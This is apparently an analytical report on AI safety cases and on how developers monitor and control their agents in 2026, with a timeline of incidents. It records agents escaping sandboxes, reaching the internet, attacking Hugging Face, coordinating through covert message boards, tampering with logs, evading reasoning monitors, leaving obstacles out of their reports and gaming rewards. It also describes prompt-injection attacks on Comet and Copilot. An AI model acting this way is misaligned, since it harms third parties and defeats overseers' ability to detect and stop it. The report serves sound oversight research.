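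Other requirements are safeguards in case this training fails. Developers would repeatedly red-team the sealed training environments, using versions of the model taken from the run itself. This partly solves the problem of red-teaming with a model weaker than the one it stands in for. Monitors would watch the run live, and a priority alert could page staff and pause the run automatically. Developers would also keep records of agents' actions that nobody can alter later, so that investigators can rely on them.

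These guidelines mostly specify what a developer should do, whereas Buhl and colleagues insist that a safety case must argue about the outcome. A company could follow every practice on the list and still have a monitor that misses half of all harmful actions. The practices would supply evidence for a safety case, but the developer would still need to set a limit on risk and argue that the evidence shows the training run is within it. The guidelines also cover only reinforcement learning, not models in use inside or outside the company, so they would not establish whether the safeguards on deployed agents are sufficient.

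In November, OpenAI reported that it had introduced a safety case process and now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, or from internal use to release. Its senior safety advisers and a committee of its board may review these decisions. OpenAI relies most heavily on containment and monitoring during training, when it is least sure of a model's alignment. As the model gains broader access, OpenAI's reasoning relies more on alignment and on controls built into the surrounding system. An OpenAI safety case for a deployed agent would therefore probably also combine arguments about trustworthiness and control.

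On 30 November, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, extended the idea to the whole industry. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), they want developers to show that sufficient safeguards are in place before building more powerful systems, with the first threshold depending on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. To set common thresholds, they suggest using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text, together with other evaluations. Perplexity could help determine when a developer must produce its evidence, but it cannot serve as that evidence because it doesn't measure how well the monitor works.

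OpenAI has a commercial reason to want common rules, since its pause in September put it at a disadvantage against competitors that kept training. But common rules would also reduce the pressure to accept a weak safety case in order to keep up.

### Criticism from safety engineering

Feakins and colleagues, who work on safety assurance at the University of York, argue that AI researchers have adopted the term "safety case" without much of the method. Researchers justify using safety cases partly by pointing to their record in other industries, but that record doesn't support safety cases that leave out the techniques those industries used.

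The main complaint from Feakins and colleagues is that AI safety cases tend to start with a finished model and argue that it is safe to release because testers did not find it doing anything terrible. An aircraft engine is safe because its designers made careful decisions throughout its development, and tests such as firing birds into it are only one step. The researchers want an AI safety case to begin with the design, cover the choice of training data and methods, and continue until the developer retires the system.

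They also find faults in the arguments. In the cyber template built on the work of Clymer and colleagues, the claim that the system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks rests directly on evidence, with no argument connecting the two. Readers have to guess why the test results justify such a broad claim. The coding agent's database test had the same fault until someone wrote the argument down.

Another objection is that safety cases for AI count too few dangers. Clymer and colleagues focus on catastrophes that cost billions of dollars or thousands of lives, whereas safety engineers treat any potential source of harm as a hazard and record it in a log. Feakins and colleagues ask whether a model that pursues the wrong goal becomes a hazard only once the damage passes such a threshold. Anthropic's April update likewise excludes honest mistakes by a model. Leaving out lesser harms and mistakes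 keeps the analysis manageable in a report about catastrophe, but misunderstandings and excessive eagerness caused most of the events that Google DeepMind's prototype monitor flagged. If an agent uses a colleague's key by mistake, the incident shows that an agent can get access this way, and a hazard log would record this for the people who write the control argument.

Some AI researchers had anticipated these points. Buhl and colleagues had noted that companies in some industries start the safety case before development and update it throughout the system's life. Clymer and colleagues had suggested that their framework could be adapted to decisions about training. Feakins and colleagues consider this too little because it still separates stages that affect one another. In September 2026, OpenAI went further towards meeting the criticism by proposing documentation while training is under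 way. Its point that each level of capability brings new complexity is also the best defence of the looser standard. Feakins and colleagues accept part of that defence. They expect many of their field's quantitative methods to work poorly for general-purpose models, and they regard careful qualitative argument as legitimate.

The criticism applies only partly to AI control. Evidence of careful training cannot strengthen a control argument, because it can only lower the estimated chance that a model will attempt harm, which is part of the argument about trustworthiness. But safeguards also have a life cycle. Anthropic's biological-weapons filter did not run on its contractor platforms for eleven months, and an argument written only at release would still have relied on the filter running there.

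Safety engineers also have a rule for deciding when to stop adding protection. British regulators require companies to make risks "as low as reasonably practicable", which means a company may leave out a protective measure only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to its benefit. Multiplying severity by probability doesn't help in choosing between safeguards when people treat a catastrophe's severity as infinite, because the risk is then infinite for every safeguard that is less than perfect.

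The rule can change the choice among the four monitor settings compared earlier. Moving from setting B to setting D costs about $171,000 for each additional harm prevented. If the average harm costs $100,000, a simple comparison favours B. But if a regulator took "grossly disproportionate" to mean more than three times the benefit, the company could refuse D only if it cost over $300,000 per additional harm prevented, so it would have to adopt D.

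## What developers say they run on their agents

The arguments in a safety case depend on which safeguards a developer runs, and on which agents. A large AI company has four kinds of agent activity to cover: staff use agents for coding and other work, models act as agents during training and during evaluations, and customers run agents built on the released models. A safeguard that suits one of these may not suit another. According to OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, models in development may not have finished their safety training. Companies also switch off some safeguards during certain evaluations to measure what a model can do. Customers' agents generally use finished models with the safeguards on, but in settings the developer may know little about.

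### OpenAI's long-running model

In 2026, a limited number of OpenAI staff used an unreleased model designed to work on its own for very long periods. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company's safeguards were not ready for it. Earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user when they met a restriction, but this one often kept looking for a way round. In one task, it was told to post its results only on the chat service Slack, although the rules of the public benchmark it was working on called for posting them on the website GitHub. After an hour, it found a weakness in its sandbox, the sealed environment meant to contain it, and posted the results on GitHub. OpenAI's tests before deployment had not captured this kind of behaviour.

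OpenAI paused access to the model. Before restoring it, the company wrote new tests based on the failures it had seen and trained the model to remember its instructions better, because OpenAI's models tended to lose track of them during long tasks. It also gave users a clearer view of what the model had done in a session and more control over it. The main new safeguard was a monitor that reads the session as a whole, whereas many older controls judged one action at a time. If the model seems to be bypassing a limit, the monitor can pause the session and alert the user.

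The user then decides whether the model may continue, so the safeguard depends partly on human review. In Anthropic's experiment, paid testers refused only 13.6% of dangerous commands. A paused session may well get more attention than a routine permission request because it happens less often, but the user judging the alert also wants the task finished.

OpenAI tested the monitor by replaying a small set of the internal tasks on which the model had misbehaved, with the new safeguards on. It reports that the safeguards caught "considerably more" misaligned actions than before and missed only low-severity ones. It did not say how many tasks it replayed or what share of the misaligned actions the safeguards caught.

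These numbers matter a lot in a small test. Suppose the replayed tasks gave the model 20 opportunities for serious misbehaviour, it misbehaved every time, and the safeguards caught every case. The true miss rate could still be as high as 14%, which is the 95% upper limit from the calculation behind the rule of three. OpenAI notes that the model did not necessarily repeat its earlier misbehaviour in the replay. If it misbehaved at only half of the opportunities, the safeguards were tested on 10 cases, and the limit rises to 26%.

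Even these limits would apply only to kinds of misbehaviour OpenAI already knew about, because it chose tasks on which it had seen the model misbehave. The monitor's designers had presumably studied the same failures.

OpenAI's examples of the missed actions also raise a question about how it judged severity. In one, all the model's commands were hanging, so it tried to stop every process it had permission to stop on that machine. The command timed out and never ran. In another, the model logged in to other machines running under its user's name and tried unsuccessfully to get into other employees' machines, for no good reason. Neither action did much damage, but in a test of a monitor, the damage an action would have done matters more than the damage it did, because a similar command may not time out next time.

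By July, OpenAI had restored limited access and, in the several weeks since, had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards. It had deliberately made the first version strict and was adjusting it to interrupt users less. This adjustment moves it to a more useful setting on the safety-usefulness curve, so the replay result for the strict version may not hold for the adjusted one. Based on this account, which describes the monitor's scope but gives no rates, the monitor is at level 2 on the five-level scale.

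### OpenAI's requirements since August

The long-running model was one system with few users, but in August, after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI introduced monitoring requirements for whole classes of activity. It now requires monitoring of all reinforcement-learning training and all evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. On 7 August it determined that Astra might reach the "Critical" threshold for cyberattack skills in OpenAI's safety framework, so it extended the requirement to all other use of Astra with tools.

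The first rule covers only training and evaluation, so it doesn't apply when an employee uses a Sol-level model to edit code, although OpenAI was already monitoring its internal coding agents under earlier arrangements. Neither rule covers a model slightly less capable than Sol, even in training. Capability is a sensible basis for deciding where to monitor first, but a weaker model with access to many systems can still do harm, as the agent with a colleague's key did at the software company.

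In the new monitoring, small detectors examine the model's internal activity at every token, or fragment of text, that it produces in a monitored run. They pass possible problems to automated investigators that use more computing power. The investigators check the agent's actions, any available reasoning and the full sequence of events for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards. These more thorough stages cover only what the detectors pass on, plus the random 5% sample mentioned earlier, so they will usually miss a pattern that the detectors do not recognise.

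OpenAI also aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring flags concerning activity. If the system identifies a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity if they cannot confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

Together, the targets allow up to an hour between the first detection and the pause. At five steps a minute, roughly the pace of the coding agent in the earlier example, an agent could take 300 more steps in that time. Half an hour gives people little time to read the evidence before they stop an expensive training run, but an agent that has found a key needs less time than that to use it. The first target also starts only once monitoring flags the activity, so a slow first stage could add delay beyond that hour.

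The rule about pausing suits a dangerous activity because it stops the activity when reviewers are unsure, whereas many ordinary alert systems let the activity continue while an alert is unresolved. How much this helps depends on how often staff meet the target. A useful disclosure would give the median time from a harmful action to the pause, along with the slowest cases, since a single slow response can allow more harm than many fast ones prevent.

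### The training pauses

OpenAI also paused training as a safeguard several times in 2026. After it recognised Astra's possible cyber capabilities, it paused internal work with the model wherever that work did not yet meet stricter security controls. By 18 August it had also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release for two weeks, while it expanded its monitoring and had red teams test its research environments. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold in mid-August, while smaller runs gave it evidence about the model's behaviour and the safeguards.

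In September, a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reports that monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed and the run continued for another two and a half hours. At five steps a minute, a single agent could take 750 steps in that time.

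If the alert had the highest priority, the pause came about two hours later than OpenAI's August rule allows. The case would still count as a success in a detection rate because the monitor caught it, so automatic shutdown needs to be tested separately.

OpenAI paused its training a second time when the security upgrades it had made after the Hugging Face attack proved insufficient, Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*. It resumed training on 1 October, after tightening security and cutting off internet access, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI as saying that internal use of its frontier models resumed the same day.

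During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its restricted environments. They found previously unknown flaws in open-source software that the company uses, and mistakes in how it had configured its own services. Some agents escaped from their sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet. They also found ways to communicate between tasks that were meant to be isolated. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems before it restarted training.

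The company took some reassurance from the exercise. In the statement The Tribune quotes, it says it found no way for agents to get online both easily and without its monitors detecting it. That claim would still hold if agents could get online by a route that took effort to find, or by one the monitors could detect. In September the monitors did detect the breach and the run still went on, so a detectable route is acceptable only if something reliably stops the agent in time.

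OpenAI deserves credit for publishing an unfavourable result. The result puts the containment at level 4 on the evidence scale, but only for the version before the repairs. In a separate pilot review, the research organisations METR and Redwood Research had found other weaknesses in OpenAI's internal safeguards. As of late October, they had not verified the company's repairs to those weaknesses.

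### What OpenAI's later disclosures add

Four weeks after training resumed, OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) described the monitoring system in more detail. The system has four automated layers, in this order: detectors on the network's internal activity, a model that reviews what they flag, an agent that investigates further, and an automated investigation. People respond to whatever remains. OpenAI tests the system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, audits its current internal traffic, and uses red teams.

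These methods complement each other. Recorded incidents are realistic but cover only known kinds of harm. Simulated attacks can include new kinds but may look artificial to the monitor. Auditing real traffic avoids both problems, but it can estimate the monitor's miss rate only if the auditors recognise harm that the monitor missed, which is difficult when tasks are open-ended.

Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, says OpenAI also requires Astra to pass an alignment evaluation before broader internal use. During reinforcement learning, OpenAI tracks how often its monitors flag misaligned behaviour and uses this to help decide whether to continue or change the run. A rise in flags can reveal a problem early, but a fall is harder to interpret because the model may be behaving better or may have learned to do the same things less visibly.

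The value of the mandatory evaluation depends on whether a test predicts behaviour in real work. OpenAI compared test and production behaviour in models that often reason about how a test works. These models respected warnings more often in production than in comparable test cases, although OpenAI had expected them to behave better when they knew they were being tested. Models that scored better on the test still tended to do better in production. OpenAI may therefore be able to use a test like this to judge which of two models is safer to deploy, even if the test gives a poor estimate of how often either will misbehave.

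The next generation of models has become harder to monitor. In some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors that read its written reasoning, according to OpenAI's system card, quoted by thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. It also showed more signs of recognising tests and was more likely to leave known obstacles out of reports on its work. OpenAI says it applied its strongest safeguards yet to the model. A detection rate measured on the older model could still be too high for the new one, and reviewers who rely on an agent's own reports will sometimes miss obstacles it left out.

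thezvi expects monitoring of written reasoning to have little value soon in the cases where it matters most, though the blogger accepts that monitors reading both reasoning and actions can still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape. The difference between the two kinds of evidence is important here. An agent can leave a plan out of its reasoning, but it can't copy data off a server without taking some action to do so. Watching actions helps less against sabotage of research, which may involve no forbidden action.

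OpenAI has also begun to publish individual cases. *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, released in September, came with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour from the previous six months. The framework is voluntary and the reports cover only what the company noticed, so they can't be used to calculate a detection rate. They do let outsiders check whether the same kind of failure recurs after a fix.

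Much of the rest is planned. Lehane wants to develop monitoring standards with other developers, and writes that companies should have to monitor for misaligned behaviour and "demonstrate that effective safeguards are in place". Demonstrating this would require at least the performance figures of level 3. OpenAI has also signed agreements with four outside assessors. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that METR will examine alignment and monitoring, focusing on OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, and that Apollo Research will assess whether the existing safeguards would detect a model covertly working against its developers.

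### Anthropic's monitoring of its own staff's agents

Anthropic also expanded its monitoring in August. It was already monitoring its internal coding agents, as described in its April risk update. At the end of August, it reported that it had extended this monitoring to most other internal agent use involving its frontier models. "Most" does not specify how much use is still uncovered, and as with OpenAI's earlier coverage figure, the uncovered uses may be the unusual ones.

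This monitoring is offline, so it checks records only after the agent has acted. It can reveal a pattern of misbehaviour and could lead Anthropic to withdraw a model, but it can't stop the actions it checks. For its most autonomous internal agents, Anthropic therefore uses either sandboxes or the auto-mode classifiers it also offers to customers. It also automatically reviews changes to its infrastructure code before they take effect.

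Employees could still start an agent with weaker protections by accident, and at the end of August Anthropic was building controls to prevent this. In the earlier case, where unmonitored agents deleted other jobs on a computing cluster, monitoring depended on who started the agents and where they ran. A control built into the system that runs the models would apply regardless of either, as long as every agent has to go through that system.

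Some of Anthropic's safeguards limit access instead of detecting misbehaviour. From early April, the company prioritised security over other work, including research where necessary, and moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. It reduced the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to model weights or customer data. Its computing clusters now block all outgoing traffic by default. Such limits have no detection rate, but engineers can test whether a connection is blocked, and they have to repeat the test whenever somebody adds an exception.

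### Anthropic's evaluations and training

Anthropic's largest gap in monitoring was in evaluations. After finding that its models had reached real systems, it paused outside cyber evaluations of its unreleased models and briefly paused its own. It concluded that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. If someone left the internet connection open by mistake, no other safeguard kept the models from reaching real systems.

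Anthropic then built a classifier to detect aggressive probing of the test environment, attempts to escape it and unexpected internet access during evaluations. When the classifier flags an action, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. The agent then gets no further steps, whereas under OpenAI's targets for alerts and pauses it could continue for up to an hour. False alarms also end the task, and if they tend to occur in the runs where the model was most inventive, they could make it look less capable than it is.

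The company also ran monitors over transcripts from its recent internal evaluations. In those that used its standard sandbox tools, it found no case of a model breaking through the sandbox boundary to reach outside resources it wasn't supposed to. It did find configuration mistakes that models had used, though none compromised a system outside the sandbox. The finding of no escapes depends on how well the monitors recognise one, but a single real mistake shows that the configuration needs checking, however good the monitors are.

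If a developer penalises the misbehaviour that a monitor catches during reinforcement learning, the model can learn to behave well, but it can also learn to misbehave in ways the monitor doesn't catch. Anthropic paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks and built a version of the classifier modified to avoid giving models a reason to evade it. Most of the training had resumed by the end of August, but some high-risk environments were still paused until staff could review them by hand, and others until an updated classifier was ready.

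Anthropic had already discarded three days of Mythos Preview's training in February, because the model had begun to write notes to an imagined reviewer and to game a reward for honesty by adding disclaimers. In April it froze all changes to its training environments for about a month, because staff were producing new ones faster than the company could vet them. During the freeze it flagged more than 10% of the environments for faults such as broken tasks or rewards that a model could obtain by cheating, and brought these back only once they were fixed.

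Before the freeze, Anthropic had discovered that it had accidentally trained on the model's written reasoning in some runs. Such training can teach a model to hide what it is doing, so a monitor that reads the reasoning might catch less in a model trained this way. Anthropic has changed its systems to make the accident less likely.

An experiment supports Anthropic's attention to faulty training tasks. Researchers deliberately trained a model on 80 real environments in which it could cheat, then placed it in simulated workplaces and security tests. The model broke out of its simulated sandbox, attacked simulated systems and repeatedly tried to get round safety monitoring in order to cheat. None of the publicly available models Anthropic tested in the same cybersecurity simulations misbehaved to the same degree. The result suggests that better training environments can reduce the number of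 harmful attempts that safeguards have to stop, but the experiment did not measure how many of those attempts the safeguards would catch.

Anthropic has asked outside organisations that test its models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to its list of practices. By default, the model should run in a sandbox with no internet access, and the evaluator should verify this before every evaluation. The evaluator should also have the model try to escape beforehand, under close supervision, and run a monitor that stops the exercise if the model goes beyond its stated scope. Anthropic resumed outside cyber evaluations on these terms. It was still preparing similar practices for partners who use Claude Mythos 5 without cyber safeguards.

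### Google DeepMind, Meta and other developers

Google DeepMind published a roadmap in June 2026 for monitoring the internal agents that write code and act on its systems. Srikumar and Nguyen quote its expectation that containing and overseeing such agents will take "increasingly costly measures". DeepMind has run a prototype monitor at a large scale, on a million coding tasks, but that is not the same as requiring every task of a given kind to go through a monitor, as OpenAI does for Astra. Flynn's statement about the plan's progress is too general to show which parts were already running.

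In March 2026, an internal agent at Meta exposed sensitive user and company data, and two hours passed before the exposure was detected. Measured response times like this would be useful from every developer, although a single incident can't show whether two hours is typical. It is also unclear whether a monitor detected the exposure or an employee noticed it by chance.

Google and Meta took part in METR's exercise in February and March, alongside Anthropic and OpenAI, and all four gave METR access to their most capable internal models at the time. METR's conclusion that agents could plausibly start a small rogue deployment therefore rests partly on evidence from inside Google and Meta, not only on what they published. But the assessment ended before the long-running model, Astra and the summer's incidents led OpenAI and Anthropic to change their safeguards. It also did not include xAI, Microsoft,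 Amazon or any Chinese developer, so its findings can't be extended to their agents.

### Agents that customers run

A developer can require monitoring of every agent its own staff run, but its customers decide how to set up their own agents. Anthropic's released models come with classifiers that check the model's inputs and outputs and block prohibited cyber activity. These classifiers mainly address deliberate misuse by people, so a customer needs a different safeguard against an agent that misunderstands a task and deletes the wrong files.

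Anthropic's auto mode is one of the few safeguards with performance figures: miss rates and a false-alarm rate. It covers only Claude Code, so a company that builds its own agent on the same model has to supply its own controls. Srikumar and Nguyen describe a bank that uses agents to check new clients' identities and credit histories. To follow what the agents do, the bank would have to record every model call, every tool and every exchange with other agents, and the cost would soon become impractical. The records are also spread across companies that don't share them, so neither the bank nor the developer can see a whole session.

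Srikumar and Nguyen describe two attacks that got past the safeguards on products that their developers had tested for safety. Hidden instructions on a web page sent Perplexity's Comet agent to a user's banking site to extract login details, and a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot let an attacker use an email to make the agent send out a user's files. These attacks show that safety testing before release does not replace monitoring an agent afterwards, but because both involve an outside attacker, they do not show how the products would deal with a misaligned model.

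Because complete monitoring is expensive, Srikumar and Nguyen advise businesses to monitor according to risk. Suppose the bank's agents run 100,000 sessions a month, of which 10,000 help to decide on loans and 90,000 summarise meetings. The bank reads all the loan sessions and a random 1% of the summaries, or 10.9% of all sessions. If harm is 100 times as common in the loan sessions, it reads about 92% of the harmful sessions, but if harm is equally common in both, it reads only 10.9% of them. The approach is therefore economical when the bank knows where the risk is. Even developers can be wrong about this, as OpenAI and Anthropic were when they neglected evaluations before the summer of 2026.

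They also propose a shared format for recording which model an agent called, which tools it used and what data it accessed. A customer could then run the same monitor over agents from several suppliers and, if all parties agreed, combine each party's records of a session. The designers would have to decide from the start who may see the records and how long companies may keep them, since a complete log of the bank's agents would contain its clients' financial details.

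| Developer and activity | Safeguard and timing | Figures or targets | Planned or unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: internal coding agents | Monitoring, in place by early 2026 | Less than 0.1% of traffic unmonitored early in the year; miss rate on open-ended work not yet measurable with confidence | Monitoring standards shared with other developers |
| OpenAI: long-running model | Monitor of whole sessions, in use by July 2026 | "Considerably more" misaligned actions caught in a small replay test | Fewer unnecessary interruptions |
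| OpenAI: training and evaluations with tools, Sol capability or higher | Monitoring required since August 2026 | Targets of 30 minutes for an alert and 30 minutes to clear it or pause | METR's assessment of monitoring, with a focus on the largest training run |
| OpenAI: all use of Astra with tools | Monitoring required since August 2026 | Same targets | Apollo Research's assessment of whether safeguards would detect covert misbehaviour |
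| Anthropic: internal agents | Offline monitoring of coding agents by April 2026, extended to most other uses in August | 25% of potentially impactful actions sampled by one monitor; false positives cut about 185-fold by a second filter | Controls against starting agents with weaker protections |
| Anthropic: evaluations and higher-risk training | Classifiers working in real time, introduced by the end of August 2026 | Escape attempts in evaluations blocked before the action runs | Some training environments still paused at the end of August |
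| Anthropic: customers' use of Claude Code | Auto mode | Miss rates of 5.7% to 17% in different tests; false-alarm rate of 0.4% | Human review still advised for high-stakes changes |
| Google DeepMind: internal coding agents | Prototype monitor | One million tasks reviewed | Roadmap of June 2026 |
| Meta: internal agents | Assessed in METR's exercise of February and March 2026 | Two hours to catch one exposure of data | |

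## What the incidents of 2026 showed about safeguards in use

A developer's account of its safeguards describes what should happen when an agent misbehaves, while an incident shows who actually noticed, how long that took, and how long the agent continued afterwards. In 2026, agents at several companies reached systems they were never meant to touch. For some of these cases, the companies or outsiders published enough detail to work out these delays.

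### The attack on Hugging Face

The best documented case is the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face in July. OpenAI was using a set of tasks called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could hack. An unreleased research model drove most of the activity, and GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. OpenAI had switched off the classifiers that normally stop its models from hacking, because they would have hidden what the models could do. The main remaining safeguard was a sandbox without internet access, which the company had tested beforehand. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the monitors that read its models' written reasoning already covered many training runs and most use of internal coding agents, but not these evaluations. The only monitoring left came from general cybersecurity tools, which look for signs like odd network traffic.

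The agents got onto the internet on 8 July and broke into Hugging Face's production systems, which serve its users, on 11 July. Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. Dubach, who relays Hugging Face's timeline on a personal site, writes that the company cut off the agents' access on 13 July and that its daily counts total 17,613 actions. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July and reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible.

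The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July, one of OpenAI's security tools flagged unusual use of accounts inside the company's research systems. Staff investigated and found the connection to Hugging Face on 20 July. Hugging Face had noticed and ended the break-in within about two days, while OpenAI took nine days to recognise that its own agents were behind it.

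### Warnings that did not stop the tests

OpenAI could have acted much earlier. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warning signs or failed to act on them. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, agents in training first got online around 26 May, through a shared service that supplied them with software. At about that time, an internal team saw both forbidden internet access and an agent using an improvised message board.

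On 26 June, agents in an evaluation gained administrator control of the same service, and a security tool raised an alert the next day. The responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and found that agents were using the service as a message board and as a route to other parts of the network. Even so, the on-call staff advised that the evaluation did not need to stop.

The agents kept the service so busy that it crashed on 4 July. OpenAI took it offline the next day, cancelled the agents' credentials and made repairs. The leaders handling the outage did not know about the message board or why it mattered. Evaluations resumed on 7 July, and by 8 July agents were online again and had built a new board.

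OpenAI's time to detection therefore depends on what counts as detection. Someone saw the first internet access at about the time it happened, and a tool caught the June break-in within a day. But 54 days passed between the first internet access and the alert that finally led OpenAI to stop the runs. A detection rate based on alerts alone would count 27 June as a success.

Stopping the agents also took longer than stopping the evaluation. Staff began ending the ExploitGym runs on 19 July, and early on 20 July they removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created. By 23 July, OpenAI believed it had shut down all work with that family of research models, but it later found another version, which it shut down on 29 July. Monitoring cannot make up for needing ten days to locate every copy of a model.

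### Whether the new monitors would have helped

OpenAI later ran its monitors over records of the incident and concluded that its current system would have paged the security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. This is plausible because the agents often wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI had used the investigation to make its monitoring better at finding this kind of behaviour in past runs. If the system it tested included those improvements, the result is weak evidence of how well it would handle new kinds of misbehaviour. A page also might not have led staff to stop the agents, since the staff who received the alert on 27 June let the evaluation continue.

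The pace of the attack can be used to judge OpenAI's later response targets, which allow up to an hour between a monitor's first flag and a pause. On 11 July, agents first extracted data from Hugging Face's production systems at 04:38 and posted working credentials to their message board 26 minutes later, at 05:04. A pause after the full hour would have come too late to keep the credentials from other agents. But the agents then needed almost 13 hours to get from running commands on one machine to administrator-level access in several clusters, so a pause within an hour would have prevented most of the later damage. A monitor that had caught the internet access on 8 July would have given staff three days to respond.

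### What outside investigators found

OpenAI allowed two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research to investigate the incident at its offices. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI first invited them for two days from 29 July, then asked them back twice, for six days in all. They could study the agents' logs only on site, and OpenAI limited the investigation to the week of the attack.

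*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used the unauthorised board from 7 to 13 July. Within four hours they had a way to cheat on any ExploitGym task. They then spent days trying to make the scoring system accept the cheated answers, partly by trying to tamper with logs. The effort was pointless, because OpenAI's scorer did not make the check they were trying to defeat. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* cites METR's report that the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages, that 700 agents took part in the attack, and that 7% of the transcripts METR examined were spoofed.

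That last figure matters because a monitor that reads a falsified record may find nothing wrong. OpenAI says none of the tampering it observed changed the logs that its own graders and monitors see. It also found little sign that the agents meant to deceive people, not just the automatic graders. OpenAI's statement and METR's figure can both be true if the agents falsified one record of a run while OpenAI kept another intact. A developer that relies on transcripts would need to show that agents cannot write to the copy its monitors read.

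The investigators also found a weakness in AI reviewers. To help read the more than 1,000 extremely long transcripts OpenAI gave them, they used AI models similar to those in the incident. Hjalmar Wijk, METR's chief scientist, said the models' analysis was often swayed by the agents' own reasoning and was "very credulous". Developers' monitors are also AI models that read agents' reasoning, so they could make the same mistake. They may do better on narrow questions, such as whether an agent went online, than on open-ended ones, such as why it did.

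The agreed scope left out a serious part of the incident, in which agents turned to OpenAI's own infrastructure from 13 to 19 July and gained full administrator access to a research cluster. Buck Shlegeris, Redwood's chief executive, thinks this probably matters more than the attack on Hugging Face for judging how severe the incident was and whether OpenAI is fixing the problem. It is also closer to what AI control is mainly meant to prevent, because agents with that access might be able to interfere with the safeguards themselves. Only OpenAI has given an account of those days.

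### Failures found by looking back

OpenAI's agents had to defeat a barrier to reach outside systems, whereas Anthropic's cybersecurity evaluations had an internet connection that should have been closed. The incidents in Anthropic's evaluations are therefore little evidence of how well its barriers resist a capable agent. They went unnoticed from April until the company reviewed old transcripts in July, which shows that no one had checked for three months whether the barrier was in place.

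In July, the UK AI Security Institute ran tests in which GPT-5.6 Sol was to attack a simulated network. According to OpenAI, the institute gave the agents live internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would, and it switched off the model's cyber classifiers. The institute intended the agents to attack only the simulation, and its instructions named several systems as off limits, but they did not say explicitly what the agents could use the internet for. The institute found that Sol had taken two unauthorised actions while looking for a way into the simulated network, and it considers the missing instruction a possible cause.

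An instruction like this might have prevented an honest misunderstanding, but it would not count as a safeguard in a control argument, because a misaligned agent could ignore it. The institute's evaluations exist to inform safety decisions, but they depended on the agents correctly guessing what the institute intended. Outside assessors, like developers, need technical limits on what an agent can reach.

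Kahn reports that after July, OpenAI acknowledged dozens more incidents in which agents under test had acted without permission on the internet. Some were cyberattacks that affected government websites in the United States and Australia, and in some cases agents leaked ChatGPT users' private images. Until late September, OpenAI had reported no such incidents from after 20 July. The list therefore grew more because the company was looking harder at past activity than because of new misbehaviour.

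### The training run of 20 September

In September, another OpenAI agent got online, this time with a monitor in place. During a training run, the agent had to identify who wrote a blog post from a set of clues. It was supposed to search only a stored copy of the web. When its searches failed, it found a way to reach a public chatbot and sent the chatbot questions, 14 of which contained clues from the task.

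The incident did little harm, but it was a useful test of safeguards that OpenAI had strengthened only a month earlier. Forkast reports that monitoring flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes, within OpenAI's 30-minute target for an alert. The run should then have stopped automatically but didn't. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), which draws on OpenAI's own report, says that someone stopped the run by hand about two and a half hours after a human reviewer acknowledged the alert.

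Unauthorised internet access seems to count among the severe alerts that OpenAI's staff have 30 minutes to clear. If so, the response took about five times as long as allowed. Staff did read the alert, but according to OpenAI, the failure of the automatic stop led to confusion about whether the run should have stopped at all.

In June too, a person had looked at an accurate alert and the run had continued. In August, OpenAI said it was working on a system to end evaluations if paged staff do not respond. Such a system would not have helped in June or September, because staff did respond. A timer that ends the run unless someone records a reason to continue might have stopped the September run within half an hour. It might not have stopped the June evaluation, because the on-call staff had decided to let it continue.

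OpenAI's safety case for the training run assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would catch it if it did. The model did reach the internet and monitoring caught it, but safety also depended on someone then stopping the run, which took hours. OpenAI has since added blocking at two independent layers. It also abandoned training that model, even though the reward system had correctly penalised the behaviour.

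### Comparing the times

The table counts the Hugging Face attack twice because the victim and the operator detected it separately. Detection times start at the event in the first column, and stopping times start at detection.

| Incident | Who or what noticed | Time to detection | Time to stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: agents in training get online, 26 May | An internal team | Almost none | About 40 days, until OpenAI took the shared service offline |
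| OpenAI: agents gain administrator control of that service, 26 June | A security tool | 1 day | 8 days |
| Hugging Face: agents enter production systems, 11 July | Hugging Face | At most about 2 days | Access cut on 13 July |
| OpenAI: agents get online before the same attack, 8 July | A security tool | 11 days | Runs began to stop the same day; last related model shut down 10 days later |
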